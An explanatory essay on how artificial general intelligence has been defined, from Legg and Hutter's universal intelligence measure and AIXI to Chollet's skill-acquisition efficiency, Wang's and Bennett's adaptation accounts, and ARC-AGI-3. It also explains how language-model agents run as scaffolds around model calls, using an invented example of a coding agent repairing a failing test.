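# Defining Artificial General Intelligence, and Whether Language-Model Agents Are Agents in the Classical Sense

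## Artificial general intelligence, agents and how a language-model agent works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that is highly competent across a broad range of tasks. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts pocket calculators, which beat any human within a narrow field, with the first large language models, which had wide range but little skill. Researchers dispute how much breadth and skill the term requires. The dispute became pressing when OpenAI announced that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with the Astra model it released on September 3, 2026. Musser notes that AI met some older definitions of AGI years ago but still falls short of others.

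The debate over artificial general intelligence increasingly concerns language-model agents. A language model is a trained neural network that takes text and gives probabilities for what comes next. A language-model agent adds a program that runs the model repeatedly, carries out the commands in its output and feeds back the results. This raises the questions of what general intelligence is and whether these systems are agents in the sense used in decision theory, reinforcement learning and multi-agent research.

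The questions are linked because the best-known definitions of general intelligence describe what an agent can do. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and note that this requires an agent, environments and a goal. Applying the definition to a system therefore requires deciding where the system ends and its environment begins, what its goal is, and what counts as putting the same system in a different environment. The answers are obvious for a chess program, but less obvious for a system that combines a language model with a replaceable program and a folder of text files.

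*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for scoring AI systems against human abilities, recommends testing the whole system, including its tools. It concedes that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the program around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might set off an arms race. Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and fast as a human brain that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long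 as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

The term spread from a different source, a book on ambitious AI projects that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). In reply to an email asking friends for alternatives, Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and say that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel dates it to "2002 or so" and recalls hearing about Gubrud only some years later. The existing phrase "strong AI" did not suit the editors because it implied that everyone else's systems were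 weak, and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

The book described AGI as requiring "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. Gubrud's test concerns the work a system can take over, while the book's description also concerns what kind of thing the system is, since "autonomous self-control" is a property of agents.

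### The agent-environment loop

Legg and Hutter take their picture of an agent from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. An agent and an environment exchange signals in turn. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how good the agent's situation is. The agent sends back an action. The exchange builds up a history,

$$o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 o_3 r_3 \dots$$

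where $o$, $r$ and $a$ stand for observations, rewards and actions. The agent's policy is the rule that turns this history into the next action. The rule may involve chance, so Legg and Hutter write it as a probability: $\pi(a_2 \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2)$ is the probability of a particular second action given everything that came before it.

Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so always guessing 1 earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin instead lands heads 80 percent of the time, two heads come up in 64 percent of rounds and one head in only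 32 percent. An agent can discover this and switch to guessing 2 only if it keeps track of past results.

The framework defines roles but does not specify a mechanism. Legg and Hutter allow the policy to be a computer program or a person pressing keys. Stricter definitions of agency, discussed later, add further conditions. The agent usually observes only part of the environment. A coding agent, for instance, observes the contents of only the files it has opened. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) includes this limit in its account of language-model agents, where each cycle consists of a partial observation, a memory update, a reasoning step, an action and feedback on that action.

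Legg and Hutter used a numerical reward to convey the goal because they could not assume that an agent understands language. A language-model agent normally receives its task as a written request, and its feedback is often text too, such as an error message. *HarnessBridge* (2026), a paper on the software around such models, accordingly writes the history update as $H_{t+1} = H_t \cup \{a_t, o_t\}$. The new history is the old one plus the latest action and observation, with no separate reward.

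### What happens in one call to a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." The program that splits text into tokens, called a tokenizer, typically keeps the common words whole and cuts the rarer "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". One method for choosing the pieces starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Each token has a number, and the model receives the text as a list of those numbers.

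The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying such probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage. For a passage of three tokens, $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$, the product is

$$P(t_1, t_2, t_3) = P(t_1) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1) \times P(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2)$$

and a longer passage adds one more factor for each further token.

The probabilities depend on the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and often to use tools. Ordinary use after training does not change the weights.

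To generate text by sampling, software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the text so far is "The test", the model might give "failed" a probability of 0.5 and "passed" 0.3, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. A random draw will usually pick one of those two, and the choice affects every later token, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Software can also pick the most probable token every time, which removes the randomness.

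A call is the whole process of turning input text (the prompt) into finished output. van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, from a prompt to an answer. A call leaves no record in the weights, so a later call can use an earlier result only if someone puts that result into the new prompt. Whether the complete system still has a memory is disputed, as discussed later. The context window is the maximum number of tokens in one call, including both input and output. In the standard design, computation grows with the square of the text's length.

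### The scaffold, its tools and stored memory

The scaffold is ordinary software that turns single calls to the model into a continuing process. Much of the literature calls it the harness, and van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a scaffold must specify at least five things: the standing instructions, the available actions, the form in which observations reach the model, how to handle the limited context window, and when to stop. Working products add much more, including spending limits, requests for human approval and error recovery.

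Tools are the actions available to the model. For each tool, the scaffold puts a name, a description and a list of parameters into the prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the `shell` tool takes a command, a working directory and a time limit (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). To use it, the model outputs structured text with the tool's name and values for the parameters. That text has no effect on a computer until the scaffold reads it and runs the command.

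*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation in its formal description. The model produces a proposal. The scaffold checks it and may carry it out, refuse it or try again, so a single model call can lead to no action or to several. The scaffold also selects and formats all the text the model receives. This gives the scaffold considerable influence over results. Zhang and colleagues tested four general-purpose scaffolds with several models on six sets of tasks, and the ranking of the scaffolds changed with the model and the set of tasks.

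Stored memory is text or other data that the scaffold keeps outside the context window, usually in files or a database. Some systems give the model tools for reading and writing it. Others search it automatically and add whatever looks relevant to the prompt. The search often compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. In both cases, stored material affects a call only after the scaffold copies it into the prompt. Developers can also put new information into the weights through further training, but van Duijn and colleagues judge this too slow for most applications that need an immediate response.

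### An agent repairs a failing test

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a small program that computes averages. The program fails an automated test, `test_average_empty`, which checks what happens when the list of numbers is empty. The example is invented, but the agent works the way Bolin describes Codex working.

**Call 1.** The scaffold assembles the prompt from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may change, the current directory and the programmer's request: "test_average_empty fails. Please fix it." The model outputs a request to use `shell` with the command `pytest test_stats.py`. The scaffold runs the command, which executes the test and prints a report. Two lines of the report matter:

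```
assert average([]) == 0
ZeroDivisionError: division by zero
```

The scaffold adds the model's request and the report to the end of the prompt.

**Call 2.** The input is now the entire first prompt followed by those two additions. This time the output is a request to run `cat stats.py`, which displays the program file. The scaffold runs it and appends what comes back:

```
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
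```

The function divides by the length of the list, and an empty list has length zero.

**Call 3.** With the error and the faulty line both in its input, the model produces a longer command:

```
sed -i 's,/ len(xs),/ len(xs) if xs else 0,' stats.py && pytest test_stats.py
```

The first half of the command rewrites the line so that the function returns 0 for an empty list, and the second half reruns the test. The scaffold executes both. The file on the disk changes, the test program prints `1 passed`, and the scaffold appends the command and the result.

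**Call 4.** The model outputs an ordinary sentence: "The test now passes; average returns 0 for an empty list." Since the output contains no tool request, the scaffold shows the sentence to the programmer and stops.

Today's models commonly produce some reasoning text before each command, and Codex also carries that text forward, in encrypted form. Apart from this, later calls depend on earlier ones through the growing prompt and the files that the commands have changed. The prompt and the files are separate records. If the scaffold deleted the whole history after call 3, the repaired program would still work, and if a colleague undid the repair at that point, the prompt would still contain `1 passed`. Zhang and colleagues mark this difference by using separate symbols for the scaffold's running record and the state of the environment.

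Because each call sends the full history, the total number of tokens sent grows faster than the history itself. If the first prompt and each later addition were 1,000 tokens long, the four calls would send 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, or 10,000 in total. Where possible, Codex only adds to the end of the prompt, so that OpenAI's servers can reuse their computation on the unchanged beginning. When the history of a long task approaches the limit of the context window, Codex performs compaction, which means it replaces the history with something much shorter and continues from there. In an early version, the user ran a command and the model wrote a summary to serve as the replacement. Codex now compacts the history automatically, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that people cannot read.

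| Part of the system | During the task | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed | Further training by a developer |
| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | Normally fixed | The scaffold, for example when the user alters permissions |
| Sampled tokens | New in every call | The model's probabilities and the random draw |
| Text in the prompt | Grows at each step, shrinks at compaction | The scaffold |
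| Stored memory, if the system has any | Changes now and then | The scaffold, sometimes at the model's request |
| Files and other parts of the environment | Change | Commands the scaffold runs, and anyone else with access |

In the agent-environment loop, the test report is an observation, the shell command is an action and the prompt holds the history. The policy is harder to identify. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model's weights as the policy, although the weights only assign probabilities to tokens. In the repair above, the scaffold also determined which text the model received, which commands ran and when the work ended.

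## General intelligence as success across all environments

Legg and Hutter score a policy by its expected success across every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simple environments more weight than complicated ones. They call this score universal intelligence. Researchers build on it or argue against it in several later definitions of general intelligence.

### From a survey of definitions to a formula

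The informal definition came out of a survey. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, listed some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They found that the definitions commonly treated intelligence as a property of an individual agent dealing with an environment, connected it with success at some goal, and made it depend on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Hence the phrase about achieving goals "in a wide range of environments". The formula puts each part of that phrase into mathematics:

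$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is universal intelligence, $\pi$ is the policy, $\mu$ is an environment and $E$ is the set of all environments included in the measure. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight.

An environment belongs to $E$ if a program can compute the probability of each next observation and reward. The environment can still be random. For example, a short program can compute that a fair coin has a probability of one half of landing heads, even though no program can predict the toss.

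Ranking agents by total reward can give different results depending on when the total is taken. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 every turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a turn. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 turns. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how much early reward counts relative to late reward.

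$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A typical random string of the same length has no pattern to exploit, so its shortest program is about as long as the string. Program length also depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter fix a reference machine, which plays much the same role as a choice of language. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can run.

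Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a $K$ of 2 gives a weight of 1/4 and a $K$ of 10 gives 1/1,024. The weights must be unequal because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. For example, the usual continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which the weights must be set some other way.

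The formula's ranking of simple agents largely matches intuition. An agent that acts at random scores low because it doesn't exploit any regularity in its environment. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that records which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than both.

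### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The formula derives from Marcus Hutter's earlier work, which described AIXI, the agent that gets the maximum score. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with a prior probability set by $2^{-K}$. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then considers every possible course of future interaction, weighs each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In the two-coin game, a long run of double heads would shift probability towards programs with biased coins, and AIXI would start guessing 2.

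AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because the chance of learning something useful already raises an action's expected reward. It stops exploring once it expects no further benefit.

Nobody can run AIXI or calculate an exact universal intelligence score, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for some output requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify all the ones that do. A search can find shorter and shorter programs, each giving an upper limit on $K$, but it cannot in general confirm that it has found the shortest. Even if $K$ were known, AIXI would have to sum over infinitely many environments and all their possible futures.

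Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI does not meet the loose standard of limit computability, which requires only that some program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. A version of AIXI that comes within any chosen small margin of the best expected reward does meet this standard.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

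A small example shows how much an agent's measured intelligence depends on the reference machine. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B. A does very well in the first environment and poorly in the other two. B does moderately well in the first and very well in the other two.

| Environment | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | $K$ and weight, first machine | $K$ and weight, second machine |
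|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2, weight 0.25 | 1, weight 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3, weight 0.125 | 4, weight 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5, weight 0.03125 | 5, weight 0.03125 |

On the first machine, the scores are

$$\Upsilon(A) = 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.125 \times 0.2 + 0.03125 \times 0.1 \approx 0.253$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.125 \times 0.9 + 0.03125 \times 0.9 \approx 0.266$$

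and B leads. On the second machine the same calculation gives 0.466 for A and 0.334 for B, so A leads comfortably. Both agents behave exactly as before. The second machine merely has a shorter program for the environment that suits A and a longer one for an environment that suits B.

No value of $K$ moved by more than one bit in the example. The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity guarantees a limit on the change between any two universal machines. Each machine can run the other's programs through a translator, so switching machines can raise $K$ by at most the translator's length. But each bit of change in $K$ changes an environment's weight by a factor of two, which was enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a change of machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

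Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be when the choice of reference machine is unrestricted. One of their constructions uses an environment that gives no reward forever after the first action AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. The reference machine puts almost all the weight on this environment, so AIXI scores close to 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. The same construction works against any policy whose first action is known.

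Another construction can bring the score of any computable policy, even doing nothing, as close to the maximum as one likes. It uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Suppose the reference machine gives this environment about 99 percent of the weight. Departing from the policy then has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, so following it is best whenever its expected reward is higher than that. Following the policy also never produces evidence against this environment, which looks exactly like a normal one until the agent departs. The best possible agent on such a machine therefore follows the policy almost everywhere. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. An AIXI built on one could follow a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which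 is worse than random guessing.

Pure prediction avoids this weakness because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so evidence eventually outweighs a bad starting assumption. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) confirms that changing the machine alters a predictor's average-case error guarantee only through constants that depend on the two machines, not on the length of the sequence. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If its initial assumptions wrongly make an action look disastrous, it may never try that action and so never correct them.

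More exploration is the natural remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent that eventually does well on average whichever machine sets the weights, but it has to take actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. Exploration fixes only the agent's behavior, but the agent's score still depends on the machine that sets the weights.

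### Computational dualism

The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett thinks the problem goes beyond the choice of weights. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he objects to treating intelligence as a property of software. Software does nothing until hardware runs it, and its success then depends on the surroundings. Bennett calls the mistake computational dualism, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances that meet in the pineal gland. Bennett thinks AI theorists have given a Turing machine the gland's role.

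Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, compresses the argument into three functions. Let $f_1$ be the software, $f_2$ the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and $f_3$ the environment, including the people who decide whether the behaviour counts as a success. The outcome is

$$f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

and a change to $f_2$ or $f_3$ can alter it while $f_1$ stays the same. Suppose identical driving software runs in two cars, and one car's processor is too slow to brake in time. A single safety score for the software would be wrong for at least one of the cars. Language models depend on their scaffolds in a similar way, so a score for the weights alone would leave out part of what produced the result.

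The objection is right about software, but it applies less directly to the formula than Bennett suggests. Legg and Hutter score a policy, which is a rule that maps histories to actions, regardless of what produces it. If the same program acts differently on two computers, the result is two policies, each with its own score. In Bennett's notation, the formula evaluates something closer to $f_2(f_1)$ than to $f_1$. It would be a mistake to treat the score for one combination of program and computer as the score of the program in general.

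Bennett's strongest evidence is the dependence on the reference machine, which would remain even if everyone agreed to test complete systems. The reference machine supplies the language used to measure how simple each environment is, and it need not be the computer that runs the agent. No fact about the agent or its hardware determines which language to use. Bennett responds by describing software, hardware and environment together and redefining intelligence in terms of adaptation.

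### Natural machines and practical tests

One reply to both criticisms is to find a reference machine that is natural enough to end the argument. The machines that produce dogmatic priors look contrived, so a principled rule might exclude them. So far nobody has found one:

- Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's own complexity, for example by counting its internal states and symbols. Many different simple machines would still pass.
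- Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another. The method needed a stable distribution over machines, and none exists.
- Another proposal admits only machines with a short translator to and from a standard machine. Leike and Hutter reply that this moves the choice to the standard machine. Their own bounds also suggest that the filter would be leaky. An ordinary program needs at most 7 extra bits to run on a dogmatic machine with a threshold of 0.01, and the translator in the other direction can be fairly short if the imposed policy is as simple as doing nothing.
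- Averaging over all universal machines does not help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that such averages yield the same class of priors as single machines do, so the arbitrary choice reappears in the weights of the average.

Another reply is to accept an arbitrary machine and build a usable test on it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) chose BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and generated environments by writing random programs in it. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being generated, so the sampling applies the weighting. Each program had 1,000 computation steps per turn to produce an observation and a reward between −100 and +100, and about 90 percent of programs stayed within that limit. Legg and Veness ran every program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting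 at random would average zero. An agent's score was its average reward over the sample.

This makes the measure practical but ties it to BF. Legg and Veness say that no standard universal machine exists and that the choice of machine can affect results significantly. A machine resembling the language Lisp would favour environments that lists describe compactly, and one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. They expected very powerful agents to score well on any machine after training on sample environments. Leike and Hutter's later theorems concern agents without such training. Training would help an agent with a dogmatic prior only if it showed the agent what happens after the actions it avoids.

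*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses this bias deliberately. Its reference machine is a language model with about 14 billion parameters, so "simple" means easy to express given what the model has learned of human culture. The test replaces Kolmogorov complexity with Levin complexity, which is computable and adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. In a typical question, the test-taker must continue a sequence such as Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The program here is an ordinary phrase, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", and its length is the number of bits needed to encode the phrase using the model's probabilities.

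Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. Difficulty and performance had a rank correlation of −0.79, where −1 would mean that every harder question had a lower success rate. The models' overall abilities correlated at 0.76 with a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. A deliberately chosen reference machine can therefore give a useful scale. However, the test covers sequence problems rather than action in an environment, and a reference machine shaped by human culture lacks the independence from human beings that Legg and Hutter wanted.

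Legg and Hutter now make modest use of the measure. Both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level. The report treats the score as formal background and calls its use of it "not literal". It concedes that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggests training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That is a sensible way to build useful systems, but it lets people decide which environments are interesting, which the formula was meant to avoid.

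The replies show that the measure still works as a family of scores, one for each reference machine. Scores based on the same machine can be compared, and an agent that does better than another in every environment scores higher whichever machine is used. Agents with different strengths, like A and B, can't be ranked until someone chooses a machine.

### What the measure takes for granted about an agent

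The formula evaluates the same policy in every environment, so it assumes that the agent has a fixed boundary. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it can be fairly compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure. A trained model should instead be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so none of those environments can contain it. Theories of embedded agency try to remove that limitation.

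The formula also needs a reward signal, from which the agent has to discover what it should do. Legg and Hutter note that this mixes up the ability to work out the task with the ability to carry it out. A coding agent given a written request mainly has to carry out the task.

Each action may depend on the complete history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. The agent does not have to use all of it, but forgetting can reduce its reward. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives reward only when the agent switches between "up" and "down". An agent that can recall its last move can easily alternate, but the crude learner described above cannot do so reliably because it keeps no record of that move when it chooses the next one. If a system summarises or discards its past, the formula scores whatever behaviour results.

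Finally, the definition sets no limit on computation. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that takes a billion years per move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They consider efficiency valuable but separate from intelligence, whereas the AI researcher Pei Wang puts adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources at the core of his definition.

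## General intelligence as efficient learning of new skills

A system can be good at a task because it learns well, or because its developers supplied the skill through programming or long training. Legg and Hutter's formula counts success either way, but several later definitions mainly measure how well the system learns. By those definitions, a chess program that beats every human but could never learn another game has almost no intelligence.

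### Chollet's measure

The AI researcher François Chollet turned this idea into a formula in 2019. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet later co-founded to test AI systems, quotes the core of it. Intelligence is "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. The definition includes knowledge and experience because developers could otherwise "buy" skill by supplying unlimited amounts of either. In simplified form, the formula is

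$$I = \underset{T \,\in\, \text{scope}}{\text{average}} \left[\, w_T\, \theta_T \cdot \frac{G_T}{P_T + E_T} \right]$$

where $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill to reach and $w_T$ is the value of that task. $G$, $P$ and $E$ stand for generalisation difficulty, priors and experience. The full version also averages over the different courses of training that could lead to the required skill.

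The scope is the set of tasks for which the score holds. A system that learns board games efficiently but languages badly has a different score for each. Chollet wanted to compare machines with people, so the relevant scope is the tasks that people can learn.

Each of the other three quantities is an amount of information relative to the length of the solution, which is the shortest program that performs the task at the required level.

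- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that remains unexplained by the shortest program that does best on the training examples. If that program already handles everything in the final test, the difficulty is zero and learning the task earns no credit.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system had before training began.
- Experience is the relevant information that training supplied, as long as it was new to the system when it arrived. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears.

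Suppose a solution is 100 bits long, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6, and the required skill and the task's value are both 1. A quick learner starts with 10 bits of relevant knowledge and reaches the required skill after 20 bits of training. A slow learner starts with the same knowledge but needs 50 bits of training, because its trainers have to repeat the lessons. A well-prepared learner starts with 50 bits of relevant knowledge and needs 10 bits of training.

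| Learner | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 |
| Slow | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 |
| Well-prepared | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 |

A test of final skill would rate the quick, slow and well-prepared learners the same. Chollet's measure rates the quick learner twice as high as the slow one. The well-prepared learner needed the least training but scores the same as the slow learner, because the measure lowers its score for its prior preparation.

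As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate these scores exactly, and they depend on the reference machine. Bennett regards Chollet's measure as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's with the same flaw. In ordinary cases, though, the choice of machine affects Chollet's scores less. One extra bit of description length halves an environment's weight in Legg and Hutter's formula, but it changes Chollet's priors or experience term for a 100-bit solution by only about 0.01. A sufficiently contrived machine could still distort the result.

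*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A retired judge who reasons brilliantly about familiar law would strike most people as intelligent, even if the judge now found it hard to learn anything new. Chollet's measure can treat the judge's skill only as the product of earlier learning.

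### Adaptation in Wang's and Bennett's definitions

Pei Wang's definition adds limits on memory and processing time. Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, quote Wang as defining intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system's developers did not fix the content of its tasks in advance, and it works in real time, so one task may interrupt another. Adapting means using past experience to predict what will happen and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands.

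An algorithm that finds its answers by searching an infinite memory is not intelligent under this definition, however many answers it gets right. By the same reasoning, AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, is not intelligent either.

Bennett builds on Wang's definition by calling one system more adaptable than another if it completes all of the other's tasks and some more. Bennett says this comparison accounts for how much data and energy a system needs. It can do so if the tasks include limits, since learning a game within ten attempts is a different task from learning it within a thousand. The comparison leaves many pairs of systems unranked, because each may complete a task the other cannot.

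Bennett defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. A scientist has to decide what to investigate, run useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. Bennett concludes that an artificial scientist needs autonomy, agency and motives. These requirements are much stricter than those of the agent-environment loop, in which anything that turns observations into actions counts as an agent.

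The three definitions give different results in some simple cases. Suppose a system masters a new game within ten moves but needs a week of computation in a data centre between moves. It scores high on Chollet's formula, because ten moves supply little information and the formula does not count computation. It does worse under Wang's definition, because it succeeds only when time and computing power are plentiful. Under Bennett's definition, the result depends on whether the tasks include limits on time and energy.

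Suppose another system comes with ten thousand hand-written skills and cannot learn. Chollet's formula counts the skills as priors, and the system lacks the adaptation that Wang's definition requires. Taken literally, Bennett's comparison ranks this system above any system that completes only some of the same tasks, even one that learned them from scratch.

Bennett also rejects the preference for simple hypotheses and proposes instead choosing the rule that constrains behaviour as little as possible while still meeting the requirements. Bennett reports that, in experiments on binary arithmetic, this raised the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 percent compared with choosing the simplest rule. The result suggests that simplicity is not always the best guide to learning, although binary arithmetic is a small domain to generalise from.

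### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

Once developers have seen a test problem, they can build their own solution into the system, and success no longer shows that the system learned anything. Xu and Ren call this the trap of developers' experience. They proposed avoiding it by generating artificial worlds with random causal laws, but offered only a conceptual design. ARC Prize keeps its test problems private and introduces a new kind of problem when AI systems do well on the existing ones.

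The first two ARC benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles. The test-taker studies a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* introduced on March 25, 2026, consists of games without instructions, rules or stated goals. It is the main attempt so far to test Chollet's idea on agents.

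The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. In one public game, the player has to discover how to rotate a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. According to the technical report, ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games test exploration, modelling how the game works, working out a goal, and planning.

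The designers tried to rely only on "core knowledge", the basic understanding of objects, geometry, simple physics and purposeful movement that people acquire as young children. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games were different from each other. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

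To set a human standard, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public, by the technical report's count, to try 414 candidate games in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. Each person saw a game once. A game qualified only if at least two people, out of about ten who tried it, completed every level. The scoring formula for a level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level and $a$ is the number the AI system used. The score includes a small, capped bonus for beating the human figure. If people typically need 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 percent and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished levels score zero.

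The score counts exploratory actions as well as those that carry out a plan, so it measures how much experience of the game the system needed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system can reason for any length of time between actions without losing points. The benchmark therefore follows Chollet on this point and leaves out the limits that Wang considers essential.

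ARC Prize's statement that humans score 100 percent means that at least some people beat each game, not that a typical person did. The results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts at the public games, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of fourteen solved another. The median action count excludes anyone who failed the level, so it describes a typical successful player.

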